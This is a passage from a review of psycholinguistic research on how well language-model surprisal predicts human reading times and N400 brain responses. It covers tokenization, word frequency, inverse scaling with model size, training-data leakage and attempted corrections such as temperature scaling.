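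The positive sign alone is weak evidence, because it holds even for versions saved after a single training step, which have learned almost nothing. Such a model assigns all tokens about the same probability, so a word's surprisal mostly reflects how many tokens it has. The size of the gains is more convincing. Zhu and colleagues report total gains over all observations, not averages, and the totals for the later versions ranged from 14 to 2,642. Two useless predictors would add about 1 to the total on average, even on the data used for fitting.

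The effect in Cantonese is also positive but small. Zhang, Chersoni and Momenian (2026), in *Do Cantonese-Adapted Language Models Better Predict Cantonese Reading?*, used data from 30 people reading a translation of *The Little Prince*. They assessed predictions of reading time by their average error in milliseconds instead of by log-likelihood. Depending on the model, surprisal reduced the error for total reading time by 0.23 to 0.68 milliseconds. Even when they added three more measures from the same model, the error fell by less than 2%. A word's syllable count and position contributed more than any measure derived from a language model.

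### How much surprisal adds

A log-likelihood gain is hard to interpret by itself, but one can convert it roughly into a share of variance. If errors follow a bell curve, the average log-likelihood depends only on the variance that the regression leaves unexplained, which gives

$$1 - \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{with}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{without}}} = 1 - e^{-2\Delta}$$

By this formula, the gains of 0.012 to 0.040 in the eleven languages mean that surprisal accounts for about 2% to 8% of the variance left over after length and rarity, when reading times are averaged over readers. Kiegeland and colleagues analysed the English part of the same corpus reader by reader, and surprisal accounted for only about 0.3% to 0.4% of the leftover variance in gaze duration. In the Chinese corpora, also analysed reader by reader, the best model in each case accounts for roughly 0.5% to 1.5% of the leftover variance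 in total reading time.

Averaging makes such a difference because individual reading times are noisy. In the Chinese corpora, gaze durations have a mean of 221 to 249 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 114 to 136. At 2 to 4 milliseconds per bit, 5 extra bits of surprisal add only 10 to 20 milliseconds to a word's reading time. If the standard deviation of 114 were all noise, averaging over 40 readers would reduce it to 18, about the size of the effect. Some of it reflects real differences between words, so the noise is actually lower. This noise can also cause a small study to miss a real effect.

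Averaging reading times hides differences between readers. Kiegeland and colleagues fit a regression with a separate slope for each reader, which is impossible once the times have been averaged.

Whether 2% or 8% is a good result depends on how reliable the human data are. Researchers can estimate reliability by splitting the readers into two groups and checking how closely the groups' average times agree. If half of the variance in the averages were noise, a predictor that explained 5% of all the variance would explain 10% of the variance that readers share. The log-likelihood gain doesn't correct for noise in this way, so it can show that surprisal helps predict reading times, but not how much of the predictable variation remains unexplained.

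Studies also differ in how they treat skipped words. Suppose four out of ten people skip a word and the other six look at it for 200 milliseconds. The average is 120 milliseconds if skips count as zero, as in Wilcox and colleagues' analysis, and 200 if the researcher drops them, as Kiegeland and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues do. With zeros included, an effect of surprisal can come partly from people skipping predictable words more often. In the Chinese corpora, skipped or missing words made up 45% to 60% of the observations for total reading time.

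### Where a word begins and ends

It isn't always clear which word a token's surprisal belongs to. Many tokenizers attach the space before a word to the word's first token. After "lamb", GPT-2 might continue with "s", making "lambs", or with a space plus "remained". The probability of the second continuation therefore includes the probability that "lamb" is complete. If that probability is 1/2 and "remained" then has a probability of 1/512, the product is 1/1024, which is a surprisal of 10 bits. One of those bits comes from "lamb" being complete, which a reader can see from the space while still looking at "lamb".

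In 2024 Oh and Schuler, and separately Pimentel and Meister, proposed counting the space as part of the word before it. This moves one bit of surprisal to "lamb" and gives "remained" the surprisal of the space after it. Others have argued that no convention is right for every experiment. Kiegeland and colleagues tried both conventions with GPT-2. Surprisal improved predictions of gaze duration under both, but it significantly improved predictions for first fixations only when the space was counted with the preceding word, so the choice of convention could change a study's conclusion.

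They also compared different units of analysis. The same twelve articles contain 2,095 words when split at spaces, 2,264 under rules that usually separate commas, 2,478 GPT-2 tokens and 13,226 characters. Surprisal helped predict gaze duration for every unit except single characters, which readers seldom fixate. However, the sizes of the gains are not comparable across units, because each unit has different observations and different values for length and rarity.

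The problem is worse in Chinese, which has no spaces between words. The corpus may divide a phrase meaning "these talented people" as 这些 | 人才, while the model's tokenizer divides it as 这些人 | 才. Zhu and colleagues merge such pieces into the shortest stretch on which both divisions agree, here all four characters. They can add up the total reading times of the merged words, but not the gaze durations. Whether that sum would be correct depends on whether the eyes left the stretch in between, which the corpora don't record. They therefore had to leave out 10% to 22% of the stretches when analysing gaze duration.

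### Separating surprisal from frequency

Rare words are usually surprising, and context makes them less so. A word's surprisal equals its rarity minus its pointwise mutual information with the context, which is the number of bits by which the context makes the word less surprising. Hopton, Re and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics* that researchers normally take surprisal from a language model but rarity from a list of word frequencies.

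Their example is "The soup was seasoned with", followed by "salt" or "coriander". The multilingual model mGPT gives surprisals of 3.0 and 8.6 bits.

| Source of rarity | Rarity of "salt" | Saved by context | Rarity of "coriander" | Saved by context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency list | 14.6 bits | 11.7 bits | 20.1 bits | 11.5 bits |
| mGPT itself | 19.6 bits | 16.7 bits | 31.5 bits | 22.9 bits |

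The context helps predict both words equally if their frequencies come from the frequency list, but it helps far more with "coriander" if they come from mGPT. Hopton and colleagues argue that both quantities should come from the same model. They estimate a word's frequency by letting the model generate text and averaging the probability it assigns to the word at each position. Because mGPT generates a disproportionate amount of Hebrew, Greek and Russian, this method underestimates how often English words occur. One version corrects for this by favouring samples in the target language.

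Across eleven languages, a word's rarity alone predicted gaze duration better than its surprisal alone, regardless of the source used. Opedal and colleagues had found the same in 2024 using a frequency list. The choice of source did change how well the amount by which context reduces a word's surprisal predicted gaze duration.

That finding means that much of the raw correlation between surprisal and reading time is due to word frequency. Without a control for frequency, a model based only on how common each word is would look fairly humanlike. Context still has an effect, since the gains reported above are in addition to the effect of frequency. In the *OneStop* data, which cover 360 readers in all, surprisal, frequency and length likewise all affect first fixation, gaze duration and total reading time.

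How strictly to control for word frequency depends on one's theory of reading. Surprisal and frequency explain some of the same variation in reading times, and a regression cannot show which of them is responsible for it. The log-likelihood gain excludes this shared variation because it measures only what surprisal adds to a baseline that already includes frequency. This is appropriate if frequency affects readers in its own right. But in the strong form of surprisal theory, rare words are hard only because they are improbable, in which case the gain understates how much surprisal explains.

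### The shape of the effect

The regression assumes that every bit adds the same amount of time, whether it takes a word from 1 bit to 2 or from 14 to 15. The main rival is a guessing account, which Smith and Levy spell out. Before each word, the reader guesses what it will be and is right with a probability equal to the word's own probability $P$. A wrong guess costs a fixed penalty, so the average reading time is

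$$t_{\text{base}} + (1-P)\,t_{\text{wrong}}$$

With a penalty of 40 milliseconds, "remained" takes an extra 35 milliseconds to read at a probability of 1/8 and almost 40 at 1/1024, a difference of only 5. At 4 milliseconds per bit, surprisal theory predicts a difference of 28. The two accounts therefore disagree most about improbable words. If people guess, a word with a probability of one in a thousand should take almost as long to read as a word with a probability of one in ten thousand.

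Smith and Levy also explain why the relation between a word's probability and its reading time might be logarithmic even if guessing is the basic mechanism. Suppose that people process a word in 20 small pieces of equal probability, and that each wrong guess about a piece adds one unit of time. Wrong guesses then add 3.2 units on average for a word with a probability of 1/32, and 5.9 for one with a probability of 1/1024. The words' surprisals are 5 and 10 bits, so the added time nearly doubles when the surprisal doubles. With more pieces, the ratio gets closer to two. If people guessed the word as a whole, the average added time would be close to one unit for both words. It is well established that listeners process words piece by piece, but the evidence that readers do is weaker.

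Shain and colleagues tested the shape of the relationship between surprisal and reading time by comparing regressions that used raw probability or surprisal raised to powers from 1/2 to 2. Raw probability predicted reading times worst. Plain surprisal did best overall, and a regression that could fit any curve was no better. Wilcox and colleagues likewise found no advantage for a flexible curve in any of the languages they studied. The data don't determine the exponent precisely, because powers near 1 did almost equally well.

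The exception was the self-paced reading data from Natural Stories, where surprisal raised to the power of 4/3 fitted better than plain surprisal. This would make very surprising words disproportionately slow to read. However, these reading times, which make up 45% of the observations, were misaligned by one word in the original release. Shain and colleagues published more than a year before the maintainers announced the error, so they probably used the misaligned times, and the steeper curve may be an artefact.

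The best evidence for the guessing account was a 2021 self-paced reading experiment by Brothers and Kuperberg, which used controlled sentences and cloze probabilities. Reading times fell linearly as probability rose. When Shain and colleagues reanalysed the data with probabilities from GPT-2, surprisal fitted better. Buggy, Cho and colleagues (2026) then repeated the experiment with an eye tracker in *Predictability Effects in Natural Reading are Logarithmic*. They found a clear logarithmic relation for first fixations and gaze durations, and it was clearest with GPT-2's probabilities. The disagreement seems to arise largely because cloze tasks cannot distinguish between improbable words.

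A logarithmic curve is consistent with readers revising their beliefs about the sentence at each word, but other evidence complicates this interpretation. Readers pick up some information about the next word before their eyes reach it. When experimenters hide that word behind a different word or random letters until the eyes arrive, predictability no longer affects first fixations or gaze durations. The early effects might therefore come from recognizing a partly seen word rather than from interpreting the sentence. Shain and colleagues reply that predictability still affects go-past times and the N400 in such experiments, and that it strongly affects self-paced reading, where readers cannot preview the next word. They also suggest that false previews may teach readers to rely less on prediction. Their reply is reasonable for the later measures, but it does not establish what surprisal measures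 in the first few hundred milliseconds.

The shape also depends on the language model. Surprisals from GPT-J and GPT-3, which are far larger than GPT-2, supported a steeper curve. Shain and colleagues suspect that GPT-3's training data may have included the test texts, which would lower its surprisals most for the hardest words and make the curve look steeper than it is. They put more weight on the result from the smallest GPT-2, because its surprisals predicted the reading times best.

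## Choosing a model when larger ones fit reading times worse

Shain and colleagues' preference for the smallest GPT-2 would have been surprising a few years earlier, when models that predicted text better also seemed to predict reading times better. In 2018 Goodkind and Bicknell compared small neural networks with models that count short word sequences. They found that the better a model predicted text, the more its surprisals helped predict reading times. The usual measure of text prediction is perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the model's average surprisal in bits. An average of 6 bits per word gives a perplexity of 64, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. By 2021 two more groups had found the same relation with other kinds of network, including small transformers.

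### The trend reverses

According to *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025), a 2021 paper by Kuribayashi and colleagues on English and Japanese seems to have been the first to report a reversal. The most detailed early evidence comes from *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022), which tested 17 transformers from three families. Models in a family share most of their design and training text and differ mainly in their number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. GPT-2 runs from 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters, GPT-Neo from 125 million to 20 billion, and OPT from 125 million to 66 billion. The human data were self-paced reading times from Natural Stories and go-past times from Dundee, about 480,000 observations in all.

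In every family and on both datasets, the smallest model gave the largest log-likelihood gain, and each step up in size reduced it. The trend was statistically significant in five of the six combinations of family and dataset. Researchers call this pattern inverse scaling because models that are better at predicting text fit the human data worse.

Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, extended the finding to GPT-3, Falcon and LLaMA-2. On Natural Stories, the largest LLaMA-2 predicted the text better than the smallest GPT-2, with a perplexity of 38 against 94, or about 5.2 bits per word against 6.6. But GPT-2's surprisals improved the fit to reading times about three and a half times as much as LLaMA-2's did.

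*Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) offers some evidence against the trend, reporting no significant relation between model size and fit on Natural Stories (p = 0.31). But it is a weaker test because it used a plain correlation with reading times, without controlling for word length or frequency, and included models with quite different designs. More worryingly, most of these studies predate the correction of the Natural Stories data and probably used the misaligned times. The misalignment can't have produced inverse scaling, though, because the same trend appears in three eye-tracking corpora.

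### The peak at two billion tokens

The early studies used small models trained on little data and the later ones used large models trained on much more, so size and training data changed together. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, separated the two using the Pythia models. Pythia's developers had trained eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order, and had saved copies during training. Each training step covered about 2.1 million tokens, and the full 143,000 steps covered about 300 billion.

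Most of the eight models fit reading times best after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. At that point, model size made no systematic difference to the fit. The fit then got worse, and by the end of training, each model fit worse than the next smaller one.

Oh and Schuler also trained eight smaller models, the largest the size of the smallest Pythia. For some of these, the fit to reading times peaked later and then levelled off. The smallest fitted worse than a model with two layers and 192 numbers per state, so a model can be too small as well as too large. When the researchers plotted fit against perplexity, models of different sizes fell on one curve, which suggests that size affects fit mainly by changing how well a model predicts text.

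The figure of two billion training tokens depends on the analysis. The baseline regression did not include word frequency, and Oh and Schuler acknowledge that adding it might change how much training gives the best fit. The figure also doesn't match human experience. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2025) estimate that a typical English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12. The best-fitting Pythia models had processed well over ten times as much text. Llama 3 had processed up to 15 trillion words, 150,000 times as many as the child.

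### Names and rare words

To find out where larger models predict reading times worse, Oh and Schuler labelled each word by its part of speech, its place in the sentence structure and whether it belonged to a name. They then looked for the groups of words where the regression's errors grew most with model size. Names were among the top two groups for every model family and dataset, and many of the other groups consisted of nouns and adjectives. After "Elvis", for instance, a large model gives "Presley" a very high probability, but earlier experiments had found that people read names more slowly than common nouns. In most of these groups, the largest model's average surprisal was more than 2 bits lower than the smallest model's.

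The errors also spread to other words, because a regression has only one slope for surprisal. Suppose readers spend an extra 48 milliseconds on a name and an extra 20 on "might". If a small model gives these words 12 and 5 bits of surprisal, a slope of 4 milliseconds per bit fits both exactly. Now suppose a larger model gives the name only 6 bits but "might" 4.5. Raising the slope to 6 milliseconds per bit partly compensates, but the regression then predicts 36 milliseconds for the name, which is too low, and 27 for "might", which is too high. Oh and Schuler found such overestimates on conjunctions and on modal verbs such as "might".

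Tokenization may be part of the reason larger models fit reading times worse. Ohio State University's *Analyzing the predictive power of neural LM surprisal*, a short undated abstract, reports that the smaller GPT-2 models had an advantage only on words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens. Many rare names are split this way, and a large model can easily predict the rest of such a name from its first piece.

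In *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) used 25 models from four families and reading times from four corpora. They divided the observations in each corpus into five groups by word frequency. In all four corpora, inverse scaling was strongest for the rarest words. The larger models predicted these words especially well, so the regressions predicted reading times that were too short.

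Pythia's training checkpoints show how the larger models' worse fit develops. In the first 256 steps, the models mainly learn to predict common words. Up to step 1,000, they also improve on rarer words, at about the same rate whatever their size, and this makes their surprisals more like people's. From step 2,000 on, the larger models predict rare words better than the smaller ones, and the errors in predicted reading times start to grow again, fastest for the largest models.

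Word frequency thus explains why the fit to reading times peaks during training and why larger models fit worse. It also suggests that small models fit better because their surprisals still depend a good deal on word frequency. Oh and colleagues leave open whether frequency affects reading in its own right or is part of predictability. If it is part of predictability, large models have learned so much that their surprisals no longer show it. Either way, frequency identifies which words cause the mismatch but doesn't explain how larger models predict them.

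### Leaked test texts

The simplest way for a model to predict a rare word is to have been trained on the same sentence. Many reading corpora use newspaper articles or novels that are available online, so the training data may include them. In *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025) searched Pythia's 300 billion training tokens and a public replica of GPT-2's training text for the longest overlap with each passage in five reading corpora. Only passages from Provo appeared in full, most of them fewer than ten times. Other overlaps of more than 100 tokens occurred at most twice.

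The researchers then trained three new models, with 28, 70 and 162 million parameters, on 20.9 billion tokens of text that never shared more than 11 tokens in a row with the test passages. The larger models still fitted reading times worse on all five datasets. Finally, they deliberately leaked the test texts by training these models on them for a few more steps. Fit fell most for the larger models, so leakage exaggerates inverse scaling but isn't needed to produce it.

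This settles the matter for Pythia and probably for GPT-2. Shain and colleagues' suspicion about GPT-3 remains, because the study did not cover that model's training data. A search for exact matches also misses paraphrases. Oh and colleagues conclude that larger models predict rare words through more complex associations between words rather than by reproducing memorized sequences. Factual knowledge would still help with these predictions, since a model can learn from thousands of other texts that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo.

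### Memory for the context

A transformer can also predict a rare word because the word occurred earlier in the same text. Nothing in the standard design makes the states at earlier tokens fade. Oh and Linzen give the example of a text that mentions an ingredient, onions, and mentions it again thousands of words later. They also cite experiments in which, when a passage was repeated, language models gave its words probabilities close to 1, while people predicted them much less accurately and did not speed up as much as readers with a verbatim memory would.

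In their study of word frequency, Oh and colleagues measured how much earlier context matters in ordinary reading corpora by recomputing the surprisals of the rarest words with only the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens available to the model. Surprisals rose as the context shrank, and they rose more for larger models, so larger models make more use of distant text. But even with nine tokens, larger models predicted the rare words better than smaller models did, so memory for earlier text can't be the whole explanation.

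Oh and Linzen describe the evidence for both kinds of superhuman memory, for facts and for the current text, as observational and preliminary. The usual corpora consist of natural prose, in which nobody has varied what readers know or how far back they have to remember.

### Attention heads that emerge in training

Aoyama and Wilcox looked for a cause in training itself. Attention in a transformer layer consists of several heads, which differ in which earlier tokens they draw on. Fairly early in training, two specialized kinds of head appear within a short time. One kind, the induction head, supports copying. If "Elvis" appears again after "Elvis Presley", the head draws on the token that followed the first "Elvis" and makes "Presley" more likely. The other kind links a word to the word it depends on grammatically, such as a subject to its verb. Aoyama and Wilcox call the sudden appearance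 of these heads a phase transition. They suspected that the peak in reading-time fit depends on this transition and that its occurrence at two billion tokens is a coincidence.

In a first experiment, they trained small GPT-2-type models with different amounts of text per training step, which changes when the heads appear. On three of four reading corpora, fit peaked at about the time of the transition, even though the transition came at very different points in training. In some of the small models this happened at about 64 million tokens, a thirtieth of the figure for Pythia. The exception was the English part of MECO, which has known data errors. The results are good evidence against a fixed threshold of two billion tokens, but they don't show that the transition causes the peak in fit.

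The second experiment tested whether the new heads themselves worsen the fit to reading times. Aoyama and Wilcox switched off one head at a time and checked whether the fit improved, and whether it improved more for heads that behaved more like induction heads. None of the 200 correlations they tested remained significant after correction for the number of tests, including a correlation of 0.7 for the smallest Pythia at two billion tokens on the Dundee data. The small GPT-2 models tended to show the opposite pattern from Pythia.

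In the third experiment, two-layer models were trained with an added penalty so that either the grammatical heads or the copying heads could hardly form. After ten billion tokens, models without grammatical heads generally fitted reading times better than ordinary models. On Natural Stories, the fit of the model with the stronger penalty kept improving after the ordinary model's fit began to get worse. Preventing copying had mixed effects and lowered the fit on MECO. In many cases, the fit still declined somewhat.

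The penalties show that changing training can reduce inverse scaling, which a correlation could not show, but they did not isolate one mechanism. The models without grammatical heads also scored lower on a grammar test, and those without copying heads used earlier text less in their predictions. Both kinds of model may have fit reading times better simply because they had learned less.

### Models that resemble word counts

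These explanations all attribute the worse fit to the models. In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) suggest that it may be partly due to what reading times measure. An n-gram model estimates a word's probability by counting sequences of n words in a large body of text. A unigram model uses only the word's own frequency, a bigram model takes the preceding word into account, and a trigram model the preceding two.

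Researchers computed n-gram surprisals from six collections of text, the largest with trillions of tokens, and compared them with average reading times for 2,449 words from the Provo corpus. Unigram and bigram surprisal generally had the highest correlations with reading times, and each further word of context lowered the correlation. Larger collections did not weaken the unigram and bigram correlations, so more data alone does not make a predictor less humanlike.

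Next they took versions of neural models saved throughout training and correlated each version's surprisals with n-gram surprisals and with reading times. The two correlations rose and fell together. For bigrams and gaze duration, the correlation between the two was at least 0.967 in each of three model families, on both Provo and a corpus of people reading a whole novel. In Pythia, both peaked near step 1,000, where Oh and Schuler had found the best fit.

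Michaelov and Levy explain this by timing. In ordinary reading, the eyes usually stay on a word for less than 250 milliseconds. Preparing an eye movement takes 110 to 150 milliseconds, so the reader has to decide to move on within roughly the first 140. By then the brain may not have finished processing even the previous word, since the N400 lasts from about 300 to 500 milliseconds after a word appears. A prediction based on the last word or two would be ready in time, while one based on a full understanding of the text might not be.

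If this is right, gaze duration in ordinary prose records an early and shallow stage of reading. A model that used the full context would fit it badly, even if readers also used the full context slightly later. This would also make sense of the finding, which Michaelov and Levy cite from other work, that better language models fit the N400 better. The account fits go-past times less naturally, because they include rereading yet also show inverse scaling. The authors reply that go-past time consists largely of the first visit to the word.

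Michaelov and Levy did not control for word length and frequency, which favours any model whose surprisals resemble word frequency. The saved versions of a model also differ in many ways besides their likeness to n-grams, so another difference could explain why some fit reading times better. Levy's earlier argument about McDonald and Shillcock applies here too, because a reader with a full grammar would also read likely word pairs faster. Michaelov and Levy accept that readers use more than n-grams, and claim only that n-grams best capture how language statistics affect the reading of natural text.

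### Instruction tuning and prompting

Developers train chatbots further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This instruction tuning did not consistently improve the fit to reading times when Kuribayashi and colleagues tested 26 models, seven of them instruction-tuned, on Dundee and Natural Stories. With ordinary surprisal, tuning raised the fit in eight of fourteen comparisons with an untuned counterpart and lowered it in six. Both Falcon models improved, while both GPT-3.5 models did worse than GPT-3.

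Accounting for perplexity makes the comparison worse for tuning. Tuning usually makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text; the smaller LLaMA-2, for example, went from a perplexity of 76 to 153 on Dundee. Among untuned models, worse text prediction goes with better reading-time fit, so the tuned models should have fit much better. Instead, they fit worse than the untuned models would predict in 32 of 34 results, which included results for two measures of the model's uncertainty before each word. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* likewise found that tuning generally did not improve the correlation with reading times.

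Kuribayashi and colleagues also tried to adjust the predictions with prompts, including one stating that people predict words less well than language models do. Instructions to complete a sentence in simple grammar gave a better fit than instructions to make it complex, but no tuned model with a prompt matched the best small untuned models, such as the smallest GPT-2. Asking the models to rank the words of a sentence by how hard they are to read worked worst. The rankings had almost no correlation with reading times, whereas the same models' surprisals had correlations of 0.16 to 0.32. Researchers therefore still need the probabilities of words in a text, which limits their choice of model because some commercial models no longer provide them.

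### Attempts at repair

Some researchers have tried to keep the large models and correct their surprisals. The simplest correction is temperature scaling. It divides the model's scores by a number T before converting them into probabilities, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to 1:

$$p_T(w) = \frac{p(w)^{1/T}}{\sum_{w'} p(w')^{1/T}}$$

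When T is above 1, likely words become less likely and unlikely words become more likely. The table shows a made-up example with four possible next words and T = 2.

| Next word | Original probability | Original surprisal | Probability at T = 2 | Surprisal at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "remained" | 0.64 | 0.64 bits | 0.44 | 1.17 bits |
| "slept" | 0.16 | 2.64 bits | 0.22 | 2.17 bits |
| "bleated" | 0.16 | 2.64 bits | 0.22 | 2.17 bits |
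| "stood" | 0.04 | 4.64 bits | 0.11 | 3.17 bits |

Liu, Škrjanec and Demberg (2023), in *Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times*, applied temperature scaling to four sizes of GPT-2 and tested the fit on three reading corpora. The best temperature was around 2.5. It raised the log-likelihood gain by 14% to 89%, usually by more for the larger models, although the smaller ones still fitted better.

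Scaling makes the probabilities less accurate as predictions of the text. When GPT-2 assigns its top guess a probability of 60%, that guess should be right about 60% of the time. On average, the smallest GPT-2's probabilities were off by about 1 to 2 percentage points before scaling and by 29 to 36 afterwards. Before scaling, the larger models were slightly better calibrated than the smaller ones. Their high probabilities are mostly justified, but people don't expect the same words as strongly.

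Liu and colleagues also doubt that temperature scaling works for the intended reason. Most of the improvement came from words of several tokens. If scaling adds half a bit to each token, a word of three tokens gains a bit and a half. The method may therefore work mainly by adding surprisal to long and rare words. To test this, they suggest retraining GPT-2 with a vocabulary that includes every test word as a single token.

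Another approach is to limit how much of the preceding text the model can use. In 2022 Kuribayashi and colleagues found that this improved the fit to reading times, especially in Japanese, and that a single preceding word often worked best. But a model with so little context can't connect a verb to a subject several words back, so it is a poor model of how people understand sentences.

A gentler version adds a recency bias, which gives nearby words more weight in attention. De Varda and Marelli reported in 2024 that this improved GPT-2's fit, but they had chosen the strength of the bias to fit the reading times, and the best value was very small. Clark, Oh and Schuler trained new models with the same kind of bias and saw no measurable improvement. They did see one with ALiBi, an existing method that applies a different bias to each attention head. Thamma and Heilbron (2025) write in *Human-like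 Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction* that ALiBi works over much longer stretches of text than human working memory, so the improvement is hard to interpret as evidence about human forgetting.

Thamma and Heilbron built the forgetting in from the start of training and did not adjust it to reading times. In their transformers, the ten most recent tokens remain fully available, and attention to earlier tokens fades with distance. They trained small models on 10 million or 100 million words of the kind of language children hear and read, and paired each with a model that had the same starting values and training order but no forgetting.

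The models with fleeting memory learned language slightly better. Their accuracy on a grammar test rose by 1.0 percentage point with the smaller training set and 2.3 points with the larger one. Yet their surprisals predicted reading times worse on both Natural Stories and Dundee. Too much training data can't explain this, because the effect appeared with only 10 million words. The predictions worsened mostly on rare words. If the models had memorized too much, they would have predicted reading times that were too short for these words, but they did not.

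This is some evidence against the view that less memory makes a model more humanlike. The fading only roughly imitates human forgetting, since people remember some words much longer than others, and a better imitation might fit reading times better. Still, the experiment shows that a more humanlike limit on processing can worsen the fit.

### Unhumanlike knowledge or unhumanlike processing

Inverse scaling could arise because larger models have memorized more facts than human readers, so a worse fit from a larger model is not in itself evidence that it processes sentences in an unhumanlike way. If two people read in exactly the same way but one had memorized an encyclopedia, that person would be more likely to expect "Tupelo" in a sentence about Elvis Presley's birthplace.

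Much of the evidence suggests that larger models fit reading times worse because of the knowledge they gain from training. The mismatch is greatest on names and rare words, which larger models still predict better than smaller ones when given only nine tokens of context. A Pythia model's fit gets worse between two billion and 300 billion tokens of training, although its design stays the same. Oh and Linzen also cite a study by Škrjanec and Demberg in which some training on biology and physics text improved models' fit to the reading times of experts in those subjects, but too much worsened it.

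Knowledge and processing are hard to separate in a neural network, however, because training puts both into the same parameters. An attention head that copies "Presley" from an earlier paragraph is learned, but it also processes text in a way that people can't match. Similar words in a sentence also seem to interfere less with models than with people. People quite often accept "The keys on the table is rusty", a kind of mistake that transformers make much less often. How much these processing differences contribute to inverse scaling in ordinary prose is unknown, and the fleeting-memory result suggests that removing one of them would not necessarily improve the fit to reading times.

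Oh and Linzen propose experiments that could separate the two causes. Researchers would record people reading sentences about facts, then ask them which facts they had already known. If knowledge is the main cause, a large model should fit well for readers who knew about Tupelo and badly for those who didn't. To test memory for the text, researchers would vary how many items a passage mentions and how much text separates mentions of the same item. Until someone runs these experiments, the most defensible conclusion is that inverse scaling occurs mainly because large models have learned more than readers and, to a lesser extent, because the models remember the text better.

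The right choice of model depends on the claim. A researcher who only needs to estimate how predictable a word is to people can use a small GPT-2 or an early version of Pythia. Oh and Schuler recommend including small models in any baseline, because surprisals from a large model fit reading times so poorly that a new effect may look real only because the baseline is weak. A researcher making a claim about a particular large model, such as LLaMA-2, has to test that model, because a good fit from GPT-2 is no evidence about it. The researcher could also analyse names and rare words separately, so that what the model has learned about the world does not hide how it handles the rest of the sentence.

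## Using brain potentials as a second measure

A model can predict one human measure well and another badly. A small GPT-2 might predict gaze durations well and the N400 badly, while a large model does the opposite, and calling either one humanlike would mean little without naming the measure. A second measure can also help explain why a model fits the first one poorly. If larger models fit every human measure worse, their predictions have probably become less like people's, but if they fit only reading times worse, reading times may not reflect everything people do when they process a word.

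Surprisal is natural to compare with the N400 because both depend on how well the context prepared the reader for the word that appears. *Strong Prediction* contrasts "The bill was due at the end of the hour", where readers expect "month", with "He kicked himself when he realized that he forgot the key", which could have ended in many ways. Unlikely endings produce N400s of similar size in both kinds of sentence, so strongly expecting a different word doesn't make the N400 larger. Surprisal has the same property because it is calculated only from the probability of the actual word.

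### Predicting the N400 on single trials

Averaging over many trials gives a clean N400 but hides the differences between individual words. To relate the N400 to surprisal, researchers therefore keep each trial, meaning one person's response to one word. They take the average voltage from 300 to 500 milliseconds after the word appears, at electrodes over the middle and back of the head, and fit a regression much like the one for reading times. In simplified form, the voltage for reader $i$ at word $j$ is

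$$a_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta^{\text{sur}} s_j + \beta^{\text{freq}} f_j + \beta^{\text{len}} \ell_j + \beta^{\text{base}} b_{ij} + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

As before, $s$, $f$ and $\ell$ are the word's surprisal, rarity and length. The new terms are $b$, the voltage just before the word appeared, and $u$ and $v$, which allow for readers and words whose voltages are generally higher or lower. Because the N400 is a negative swing, $\beta^{\text{sur}}$ should be negative.

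In *The ERP response to the amount of information conveyed by words*, Frank, Otten and colleagues (2015) applied this method to 24 people reading 205 sentences from novels. They examined six brain potentials but had a firm expectation only for the N400, so they searched for effects in half of the readers and tested them in the other half. The test confirmed only the N400 effect. An increase of one standard deviation in surprisal made the N400 larger by 0.17 to 0.22 microvolts, and the difference between the least and most surprising words was about 1 microvolt. By comparison, the automatic filter for bad trials removed only those that exceeded 100 microvolts. Measuring such a small effect reliably took almost 32,000 trials.

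Frank and colleagues compared models that count word sequences, recurrent networks (which carry a running state from word to word) and grammars that build phrase structures. The better a model predicted text, the better its surprisals fitted the N400. The grammars explained nothing that the other models missed, so the researchers concluded that readers don't use hierarchical structure to predict the next word. Levy's bottleneck argument makes that conclusion doubtful, because the result concerns only the probabilities that these particular grammars assigned, and a better grammar might assign different ones.

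### One explanation for several N400 effects

In natural prose, likely words also tend to be plausible and related in meaning to what came before. *Strong Prediction* separated these properties with 125 sentence beginnings, each with four possible endings. Fifty people read the sentences, and other groups gave cloze responses and rated plausibility. The table shows averages over the sentences of each type.

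| Ending of "It's hard to admit when one is ..." | Type | Cloze probability | Rating (5 = very implausible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "wrong" | Best completion | 49.8% | 1.4 |
| "incorrect" | Related to the best completion | 2.3% | 1.5 |
| "lonely" | Unrelated | 2.3% | 1.5 |
| "screened" | Implausible | 0% | 4.3 |

The researchers measured how much each predictor improved a regression that already contained word frequency and the number of similarly spelled words. They reported chi-squared, which is twice the total log-likelihood gain on the data used for fitting. It was 126.6 for surprisal from GPT-3, 114.5 for plausibility ratings, 31.6 for cloze probability, and 30.6 and 49.1 for two measures of how similar the last word's meaning was to that of the rest of the sentence. Once surprisal was in the regression, neither plausibility nor similarity to the context improved it. Effects that earlier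 work had attributed to separate causes could therefore all come from predictability.

The advantage over cloze probability fits the earlier finding in *So Cloze yet so Far* (Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen, 2021) that language statistics predict the N400 better than people's guesses do.

In one case, GPT-3's surprisals predicted larger N400s than were observed. Endings related to the best completion, such as "incorrect", produced N400s almost as small as the best completions did. Adding similarity to the best completion as a predictor improved the fit slightly, but the improvement was significant only before correcting for the number of tests.

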